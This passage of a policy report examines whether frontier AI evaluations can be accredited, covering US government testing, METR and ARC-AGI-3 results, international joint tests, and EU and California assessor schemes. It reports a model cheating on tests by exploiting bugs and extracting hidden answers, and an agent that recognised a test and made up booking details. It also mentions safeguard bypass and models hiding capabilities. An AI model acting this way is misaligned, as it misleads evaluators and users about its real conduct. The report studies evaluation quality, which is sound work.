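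The two accounts differ on details but agree that the White House has tightened its hold on the centre. If they are right, Cairncross supervises some of the centre's senior staff and helped to stop its reports. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though the Associated Press gives no example of this. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

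The centre had probably not left NIST, although the Associated Press calls it independent. The same article refers to its "parent institute", whose head is the acting director, and NIST still presents the centre on its website.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June, the US government imposed export restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, based on unpublished evidence. It acted soon after Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told White House officials that researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and of the more advanced Mythos 5, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS.

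The administration released little about what the researchers had found. A Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy in an interview that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the researchers' report thought other models could do some of the same things and the government had overreacted. Anthropic made a similar argument. If they were right, suspending one company's models did little to reduce the danger, and people using other models with the same weakness needed a warning if the danger was as serious as the administration believed.

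Foreign users of Fable 5 had to accept the American decision without seeing the finding behind it. A Spanish bank that used the model to look for flaws in its software, for example, would have lost it overnight and needed a replacement. Neither the bank nor the Spanish authorities could have known whether the replacement had the same weakness.

A report could have been useful without revealing how to repeat the attack. It could have named the model version, described the kind of safeguard that failed and the harm this made possible, and compared the result with results from other models. The GLM-5.2 report gives most of this information about a Chinese model.

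Such episodes may also push foreign users towards models that the US government cannot switch off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the suspension, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that American restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects few foreign businesses to depend heavily on models that "can be unplugged overnight".

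### The centre against the standard

The table uses the same requirements applied to the British institute. It separates the two assessments of Chinese models from the government's work on American models because the public evidence for the two differs so much.

| Requirement | Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | American models since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Partly met: the setup for GLM-5.2 was mostly fair, but the mandate favours American technology | Not publicly known; the mandate is the same, and White House officials reportedly supervise senior staff |
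| Confidentiality | Not publicly known; less at stake with open weights | Partly known: the order calls for protection of developers' secrets, but the detailed terms are unclear |
| Suitable, validated methods | Partly met: staff reproduced some of Z.ai's scores, but outsiders cannot check the private benchmarks | Not publicly known |
| Measurement uncertainty | Partly met: error bars do not cover the testers' skill | Not publicly known |
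| Reporting | Mostly met for GLM-5.2; the Kimi K3 assessment is preliminary and shorter | Not publicly known; outsiders mainly see comparison scores |
| Complaints | Not publicly known | Not publicly known; the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Outside assessment | Not met, though outsiders can repeat the public tests | Not met |

### What could a foreign authority rely on?

A Japanese authority that wanted to check the GLM-5.2 assessment could download the model, run ExploitBench with the same limit of 300 messages per task, and see whether the score was similar. It would need its own version of PortBench. It could not even find out whether the NSA had tested two covered frontier models in the same way.

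The criteria are a problem in both cases. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has no pass mark, so the Japanese authority would have to choose its own, as it would with a British report. The NSA's designation has a threshold, but it is classified. If Japan treated covered models more strictly, its rule would depend on a number that it didn't know and that the NSA could change without telling it.

A foreign government would also want to know the reasons behind a result. In the GLM-5.2 report, the centre explains how it reached its conclusions and where it disagrees with the developer. Under the executive order, the US government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An allied government might learn more through intelligence channels, but it could struggle to justify a decision to a company or a court using classified information.

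Nobody has an obvious way to appeal against the centre's results. Someone who thinks an accredited laboratory has made a mistake can complain to the laboratory and then to its accreditation body. Z.ai could complain to the centre or to NIST, but no outside body could order a retest. Under section 5, the executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. An American developer can stay out of the voluntary framework, but Anthropic's experience shows that staying out would not protect it from export controls.

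### The case for secrecy

The government has a good reason to classify its benchmark. If it published the test, adversaries could work out which attacks it can and can't detect, as Hickok acknowledges, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The NSA also has expertise that a civilian centre with $10 million a year would struggle to match. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, agreed that the NSA should be involved.

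Hickok replies that the order keeps far more than the test questions from the public. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. By contrast, agencies that approve drugs or check vehicle safety use published criteria and keep records that courts can review. She doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA "to certify AI systems for their use". The order does not ask the NSA to certify anything, but foreign governments would need similar trust to rely on its designations.

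Her argument is stronger for the criteria and the reasons than for the test itself. The government could state in general terms how capable a model must be to count as covered, without revealing any exploits. The drawback is that a developer could aim to stay just below the line or train its model to hide what it can do. But the centre's own partners do publish some information about their tests. In October 2026 Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark built with CAISSI, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale withheld the data so that models could not train on it, but disclosed that the test had 600 questions and that models generally got about half of the dual-use ones right.

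The NSA could publish a similar notice for each covered model, giving the version, the test date and the threshold in words. A foreign authority would then know which models the US government considered dangerous enough to cover, and roughly why. It would still have to trust the result, since nobody outside the US government could repeat the test.

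## Are frontier AI tests mature enough to be accredited?

Some frontier AI tests are probably mature enough to be accredited. A laboratory could seek accreditation now for reporting in how many runs a named version of a model solved particular tasks under stated conditions. Governments usually want to know more, such as the most a model could do when skilled people use it, or how long its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. The methods for answering those questions are not yet good enough for accreditation.

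Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must validate its methods, tie its results to a known reference, evaluate their uncertainty, use a defined rule when it gives a verdict, and compare its results with those of other laboratories. Accreditation bodies already apply these requirements to cybersecurity testing, which has problems similar to those of AI testing: testers mostly report verdicts rather than quantities, and their tools change constantly. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (Gatri et al., 2026) studies an accredited laboratory in Tunisia that tests connected devices and industrial systems. Gatri founded the laboratory, and the study covers no other, so it is better evidence that accreditation is possible in such a field than that it works well.

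### Does the test measure the right thing?

Validating a test of a frontier model is difficult because the model can succeed without the ability in question, or fail despite having it.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

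| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable.

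METR had a standard rule, so an assessor could have checked that its staff followed it, and a second laboratory using the same rule might have got a similar figure. But a repeatable result isn't necessarily valid, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for a different skill.

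The test suite also has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so results in that range are unstable. Accredited laboratories deal with such limits by stating the range over which a method works. For time horizons, that range might end at 16 hours, which would exclude two of the three figures above and part of the interval around the third.

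METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to give opinions like this if authorised staff give them and the laboratory documents their basis.

Faulty tests can make a model look weaker than it is. In 2025, members of an international network of AI institutes ran 79 hacking tasks ten times on each of two models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, searched the transcripts for signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, and found them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts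 to fail. A more capable model would probably have worked around many of these faults, so the scores partly measured how well each model coped with them.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes gave AI agents ordinary office tasks. One agent could not open a flight-booking site, reasoned that it was in a "demo/test environment", and made up the reservation details. The institutes rarely saw such explicit reasoning, and only in the flight-booking task. But a run like this is poor evidence of what the agent would do for a real traveller, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

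### Which model, under which conditions?

A laboratory can record exactly what it tested and how, so that someone else could set up the same test, even though it can't trace a model's score to a national standard as it can a temperature reading. That record has to include the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The harness passes on instructions, carries out the model's actions and affects how much information is kept from one step to the next.

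In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others:

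| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses and different levels of reasoning effort. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the gap is still large. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about three with the other.

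Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A kettle test involves similar choices, such as how much water to boil, but the safety standard sets these for every laboratory. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each evaluator chooses its own conditions.

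Developers have a stake in the choice of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues for one that retains the model's reasoning and condenses conversations. OpenAI may well be right that the official harness hid much of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. A laboratory can accept a good technical argument from a developer, but an assessor would want to know who made the decision and whether competing developers had the same chance to suggest settings.

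Readers can also lose track of the test conditions once a score circulates. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the older model's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. An accredited laboratory has to report the test conditions needed to interpret a result, but it can't make other people include them when they cite the score.

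The Tunisian laboratory deals with changing tools by storing the raw output of each test, the versions and settings of the tools, the identity of the device and the rule used to reach the verdict. It also stores a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. An AI laboratory could keep the same records for its harness, but it would need the developer to confirm that a proprietary model did not change during testing.

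### How uncertain is a score?

Suppose two laboratories each run the same model ten times on the same simulated attack. The first records three successes and the second records six. These numbers are realistic, since UK AISI has published results of 3 and 6 successes in 10 for two checkpoints (saved versions of a model). One of AISI's checkpoints may really have been better, but the two laboratories tested the same model and want to know whether their results conflict.

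Each laboratory can first calculate a 95% exact interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with its result. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the laboratory would see three or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%.

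The calculation assumes that each run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. Laboratories can't take this for granted, as UK AISI's July incident showed.

More runs narrow the interval but take more time and computing. In the network's hacking tests, the uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. But that score was averaged over a whole benchmark, and ten runs are still few for a single long task. On about half of the 79 tasks (49% for one model and 57% for the other), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so one attempt per task would have been a poor guide to what either model could do.

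Repeating a test can't reveal errors that affect every run, such as a badly chosen setting. The network therefore varied several settings, including the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that most of these changes made little difference, though a higher temperature lowered one model's scores. They call this model Model E in their analysis but Model F in their summary of the findings. An accredited laboratory's review procedures should catch this kind of inconsistency before a report goes out.

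Doubling the computing budget also made almost no difference, but the participants warn that this may not hold for more capable models or other benchmarks. A laboratory therefore couldn't work out the uncertainty once and apply it to every later model. It largely can with kettles, because the thermometer performs much the same on each one.

### Turning a score into a verdict

Suppose a government classes a model as dangerous if it succeeds in the simulated attack more than half the time. A cautious laboratory could declare the model over or under that threshold only if the whole 95% interval lies on that side of 50%. With ten runs, it would need at least nine successes to declare the model over and at most one to declare it under. Two to eight successes would be inconclusive, and both results in the example fall in that range.

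The government could instead treat a model as dangerous unless the whole interval lies below 50%. This would produce more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. The choice is a policy question because it depends on who should bear the risk of a mistake. The laboratory's job is to agree on the rule before testing and apply it the same way to every developer.

The cybersecurity study gives some evidence that clear rules help. The laboratory assessed a product against the 41 applicable provisions of a European security standard for consumer devices. In the first draft, 40 verdicts were inconclusive and one was a fail. Reviewers then applied explicit decision rules and linked the verdicts to specific evidence. The final version had 38 passes, one fail and two inconclusive verdicts. Gatri and colleagues attribute the change mainly to better evidence and clearer rules rather than further testing.

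A generous reviewer could also have produced fewer inconclusive verdicts, so the reduction does not necessarily mean the verdicts became more accurate. The reviewers were not uniformly generous. They changed one inconclusive verdict to a fail after finding that the draft had wrongly left out a mandatory requirement, but they also changed the draft's only fail to a pass. The laboratory had a published standard with individual provisions to check, and the lack of one would be the biggest problem for an AI laboratory that copied the method.

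Another AI model, called a judge, often grades AI tests. In the network's tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, one judge disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and a second judge in 23% to 41%. Judges tended to be more lenient than people. A gap of a few points between two models' scores could therefore come from the judge.

The accreditation bodies UKAS and DAkkS have published guidance for assessors that use AI in their own work, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. It adds no new requirements, but states that current accreditation frameworks do not allow assessors to delegate final decisions on conformity to an AI system. A judge model, which grades another model's answers, could therefore supply evidence about whether the tested model met a requirement, but a person would have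 to make the decision. If the laboratory reports only a score, the judge model is part of the test method, and the laboratory would have to validate it, for example by having people regrade a sample of answers.

### When laboratories compare results

Laboratories often compare numerical results with a normalised error score. For the two in the example it is

$E = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{U_1^2 + U_2^2}}$

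where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the success rates and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are their uncertainties. The usual rule is that results agree if $E$ lies between −1 and 1. Take $U$ as twice the standard error, which for a success rate $x$ over $n$ runs is $\sqrt{x(1-x)/n}$. With $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, the uncertainties are about 0.31 and 0.29, so

$E = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.31^2 + 0.29^2}} \approx 0.71$

The laboratories' results count as agreeing, although one laboratory saw twice as many successes as the other. If the rates stayed at 60% and 30%, $E$ would reach exactly 1 at 20 runs each, so the same gap would count as disagreement only with more than 20 runs each. At 30 runs each, with 18 and 9 successes, $E$ would be about 1.22.

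This calculation assumes independent runs, the same model version and the same conditions, and it counts only the uncertainty from chance. It also relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples. A laboratory with no successes in ten runs would get a standard error of zero, as if its result were certain. Under the formula, 0 and 3 successes in 10 would then disagree ($E$ is about 1.04), even though 3 and 6 agree.

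An exact test avoids that problem. If both laboratories had the same chance of success on each run and recorded nine successes in total, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. With 20 runs each and results of 6 and 12, the figure is still about 11%. Ten runs each are therefore too few to show whether either laboratory made a mistake.

The Tunisian laboratory had adopted the normalised error score for its comparisons although its results were passes and fails. In 2025, assessors recorded this as a minor finding and also found that the laboratory had no plan for taking part in comparisons. Gatri and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity laboratories need comparisons designed for judgement-based results. AI laboratories need them too, and in a good design two laboratories might compare their results task by task and regrade each other's transcripts.

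### The network's joint tests

The network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run joint tests that could grow into such comparisons. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led that test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

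The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents and had two parts. For the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the participants graded the transcripts for their own languages, so this part compared graders more than laboratories. The other part tested hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office, UK AISI and Australia as the three members that ran these tests. They started from a common set-up, and each then varied different settings. The US centre did not take part, but one of the two hacking benchmarks ran on its software.

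The institutes said their main aim was to learn about methods, not to score models. They used two judge models instead of one and, after feedback from the previous round, kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main sheets to avoid influencing the graders. They also learned to settle ambiguous cases in advance. For example, if an agent sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, one grader may consider it a leak and another normal medical practice. The two graders would then report different failure rates for the same transcripts without either having made a technical mistake.

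The 2026 study by Singapore and Korea came closer to a comparison between laboratories. Each institute contributed six scenarios, such as handling a refund or writing a public help page from internal records. Each then built its own test environment and ran all 12 scenarios ten times on the same three models. An agent had to complete the task without mishandling sensitive information. These are the numbers of runs that met every criterion:

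| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Korea | A | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 |
| Korea | C | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 |

Baek and colleagues stress that the scores varied between the institutes and take this as a sign that results are hard to reproduce with separately built systems. Their table can be read more hopefully, because five of the six pairs differ by less than five percentage points. Singapore also left out 17 runs that hit its step limit. If these count as failures, the institutes' totals for the Korean scenarios differ by at most one.

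The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it met every criterion in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. The normalised error for this pair of results is about 1.3, so by the usual rule the institutes disagree. But the 60 runs are ten repeats of only six scenarios, so the formula understates the uncertainty in generalising to other tasks.

Model B handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but the two countries disagreed about whether it did the job properly. A regulator concerned only with leaks could have used either result, but a company choosing an office assistant would have reached quite different conclusions depending on which it used.

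Similar total scores can also hide differences. Model C did about equally badly on the Korean scenarios in both environments. But 19% of the safety criteria in Korea's runs, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's, did not apply because the agent had failed before it reached the risky step. A laboratory that reported only the share of criteria met could make an incompetent agent look safe, since an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. The institutes therefore tracked these cases separately.

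The institutes deliberately kept the differences between their environments, so the study wasn't a proficiency test. In Korea's version the agent could call the simulated user as a tool, while in Singapore's it talked to the user directly. A low score could therefore reflect the environment rather than the skill of the people who built it. Both institutes also used the same model as judge and simulated user, so a shared error could go unnoticed, as in a key comparison. A proficiency test would probably need two rounds, one with identical software to check how each laboratory runs a test, and another with separate software to see how much the design affects the results.

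### Would accreditation fix immature methods in place?

One objection to accrediting AI tests now is that it would preserve methods that are still poor. An accreditation cycle can last five years, while the ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra within a few months. Once a laboratory has paid to have a test accredited and a regulator has written it into a rule, both have reasons to keep it after it stops being informative. Developers would also have time to train their models for the test.

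Supporters of early accreditation can reply that it could cover competence and process first. ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't prescribe particular test methods, and a laboratory may replace a method if it validates the new one. UKAS and DAkkS similarly note that, for assessors that use AI, the accreditation standards set general duties while other standards contain the technical specifications.

An assessor could already check quite a lot:

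- whether the laboratory records the model version, harness and settings;
- whether it decides how to score cheating before it sees the results;
- whether it checks its tasks for faults;
- whether people review the judge model's grades;
- who can change or block a report.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the review was only meant to protect confidential information, and the review did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An accreditation assessor would not need to know how to measure a time horizon to ask for a contract that gives METR more independence.

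The reply is persuasive, but "process first" can't mean accrediting process alone, because accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers named tests or types of test. The first accredited tests would therefore have to be modest, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks with known solutions and a published harness, and the accreditation would not cover the evaluator's broader conclusions about risk. Certifying an evaluator's management system instead would avoid the need to name tests, but would give no assurance about its results.

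A carefully written scope could also limit the damage when a test becomes outdated. Suppose an accreditation body had accredited a time-horizon test like METR's with an upper limit of 16 hours. When Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in 2026, the laboratory could have reported only "at least 16 hours" under its accreditation. To give a figure for the next model, it would have had to write longer tasks, measure how long skilled people take to do them, and validate the test again.

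## Which bodies and laws already accredit or register private AI evaluators?

Accreditation bodies already accredit private firms for some AI work, mostly for auditing how organisations manage AI. California must write criteria by 2028 for designating expert evaluators, and it will register AI auditors from 2029. None of these schemes yet approves anyone to test whether a frontier model can break into a network or help someone build a weapon. The EU expects outside evaluators to run such tests, but it lets developers choose the evaluators.

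### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. To be certified, a company must assess its AI systems' risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Auditors from a certification body interview staff and check a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

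Certification bodies can seek accreditation for this work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general requirements for them, and the newer ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology and how much time they need for an audit.

UKAS set up a project to accredit these certification bodies and watched them audit clients in the UK, the US, China and India. In September 2025 a first group of seven was close to accreditation and twelve more were applying. One of the seven was BSI, a company that is also Britain's national standards body. By late November it held accreditation from both UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body, the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

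Under the recognition arrangement, one accreditation should have been enough. BSI describes its two accreditations as a source of confidence in markets from the US to China, but Brexit would be a more practical explanation. The EU regulation that obliges national authorities to accept each other's accredited assessors no longer covers British ones, so a firm that wants legal standing in the EU needs an accreditation from inside it. If that was BSI's reason, then one accreditation was not enough for the company to be accepted everywhere it wanted to work, even in a field with a published international standard.

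The certificate also does not show what a model can do. An auditor who certifies a kettle factory's quality management system confirms that the factory decides how hot a handle may get, measures handles and deals with bad batches, but does not measure the handle of the kettle in the shop. An AI developer can likewise satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 by assessing the risk that its model helps hackers, recording the result and having a responsible manager accept the risk. The standard sets no limit on how good at hacking the model may be.

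In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, another of the seven firms in the UKAS project, had certified its AI management system. Fifteen months later, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The two findings are compatible. A hospital could not have learned from the certificate whether Mythos threatened its systems, though it might have learned something about whether Anthropic would notice and handle a problem.

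BSI claims more than this in a statement published by ITWeb, saying that certification demonstrates that a client's AI systems "are developed and managed responsibly, transparently and ethically". An audit of procedures can support a claim about how the systems are managed, but it is weak evidence that the systems themselves behave ethically, because the auditors do not test them.

Accreditation bodies and certifiers want to go further. Smith chairs the AI Quality Infrastructure (AIQI) Consortium, which UKAS formed from accreditation bodies, assessors, standards organisations and research institutes. He says its ambitions include harmonised approaches to AI testing and mutual recognition of AI certifications. The general recognition arrangement already covers management system certification, so the second ambition suggests that the consortium's members do not expect that arrangement to be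 enough for AI.

### Why the UK started with people

On 3 September 2025 the UK government published its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, a plan for the private firms that check other companies' AI. The government considered three ways to help buyers tell good firms from bad ones: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms.

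The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose to start with the professionals. It planned to bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, on which a certification or registration scheme could later build. It did not start with accreditation, mainly because accreditation bodies need agreed standards to assess firms against, and AI assurance had few. The techniques were also changing quickly, and a code of ethics for auditors can stay the same when a test goes out of date, unlike an accreditation for that test.

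This is a reasonable order, but professional standards leave a gap. A certified professional can work for a firm that lets clients edit reports, or that never checks its test software for faults. ISO/IEC 17025 exists largely to prevent such organisational failures. A foreign authority would want to know about both the people and the firm.

The two routes could eventually be combined, because accreditation bodies can also accredit organisations that certify people, and the recognition arrangement covers that activity. UKAS describes its project as aligned with the roadmap. That is partly fair, since ISO/IEC 42001 is the part of the field with an agreed standard. But UKAS earns fees from accreditation, so it has a reason to emphasise the overlap.

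The roadmap covers the whole assurance market, which UKAS puts at £1 billion. Most of this work concerns ordinary uses of AI, for example checking whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly. UK AISI still runs the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the government did not propose handing them to assurance firms.

### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a conventional scheme of approved assessors, but the scheme applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category based mainly on what a system is used for. Examples are systems that select job applicants, decide who gets a loan or identify people from their faces.

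A notified body is an assessor that an EU country has designated to check products before they go on sale, and whose name it has notified to the European Commission and the other member states. The applicant asks a national notifying authority for designation and must show that it is competent, independent and able to protect confidential information. It can do this with an accreditation certificate or other documents. The certificate shortens the period in which the Commission and the other member states can object, from two months to two weeks.

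Under the Act, a notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not help design such systems or sell advice about them. But it may use the systems it assesses where it needs them for its own operations, so it avoids the difficulty that ISO/IEC 17020 creates for inspectors who work with AI.

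Few developers will have to use a notified body, because most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves. The main exception is biometric systems, which must have an outside assessment if the provider has not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or if no such standards exist. Where AI forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the assessors already responsible for that product assess the AI too.

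Sims reports in *BSI secures accreditation to assess high-risk AI biometric systems* that the RvA granted BSI a temporary accreditation covering biometric systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions or sort people into categories by physical or behavioural traits. An EU country still has to designate BSI before it becomes a notified body. But the accreditation is much closer to product testing than a management system certificate is, and it shows that an accreditation body can define a scope for judging an AI system. The scope doesn't include general-purpose models. Unlike those models, a face recognition system has one task, and an assessor can count how often it names the wrong person.

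Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows an assessor established outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The trade agreement between the UK and the EU does not provide for general recognition of each other's assessors, so a British firm would have to wait for a new agreement or work through a company inside the EU.

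### Why general-purpose models follow another path

Article 39 would not help a foreign evaluator of frontier models in any case, because the AI Act gives notified bodies no role in assessing general-purpose models. An assessor can judge a high-risk system against its intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never planned. The EU therefore requires the developers of the most capable models, which it classes as having systemic risk, to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. The Commission supervises these developers.

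If the Commission doubts that a developer complies, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. An American or British evaluator could in principle supply such experts, but the Commission would choose them case by case, and there is no standing list of accredited laboratories to draw on.

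The EU involves private evaluators mainly through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which developers may sign to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories use independent external evaluators as well as testing their models themselves. These tests cover risks that state institutes also work on: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

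The Code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk, technical skill in testing models and adequate information security. The developer judges whether they meet these requirements. The developer can also do without external evaluators if it shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early enough through a public call and found no qualified evaluators.

An accreditation scheme could make the second exception easier to check. If a developer reports that it found nobody qualified, the Commission has to work out whether evaluators were really lacking or the developer was too choosy. With a public list of accredited evaluators, it could ask which of them the developer had approached. The Code currently goes further into dangerous capabilities than any other scheme, but it has the least formal process for approving evaluators.

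### California's designation law

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on private assessors, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 covers which evaluators the state will recognise as experts, and AB 1405 covers who may carry out certain audits.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency has to write application requirements and criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors that it designates for their expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The law sets no date for the first designation. An applicant has to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether the applicant

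- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and explain the methods behind the assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses.

The company under assessment may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance if an IVO misrepresents something in a report or has cybersecurity lapses.

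This covers much of what an accreditation assessor examines, but it differs in a few ways that matter to other countries. The law doesn't require anyone from the agency to watch an applicant run a test, and no peer from another country will check the agency. The agency also doesn't have to use ISO/IEC 17025, though it must consider existing national and international standards and align with them where practicable. It must also let companies reuse reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable. The agency could read that clause as allowing an accredited foreign laboratory's report.

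The definition of an IVO is broad enough for a designation to cover dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. However, the law applies the criteria above to a system or model "in operation", and GovBuddy's text does not define the phrase. It may exclude models that are finished but not yet released, and state institutes do much of their testing at that stage. The agency could clarify this when it writes the criteria.

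Earlier drafts dealt with dangerous capabilities directly. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes. In one version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private regulators for three years at a time, and each applicant would have needed a plan for named risks, including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves out of a developer's control. A later version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have let audits include assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law contains neither the list of risks nor the standard.

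The legislature also dropped a provision that would have protected developers in court. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. Nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or sell AI in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The law provides for approving assessors, but assessments will happen only if developers, insurers or courts want them.

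### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors but not for developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

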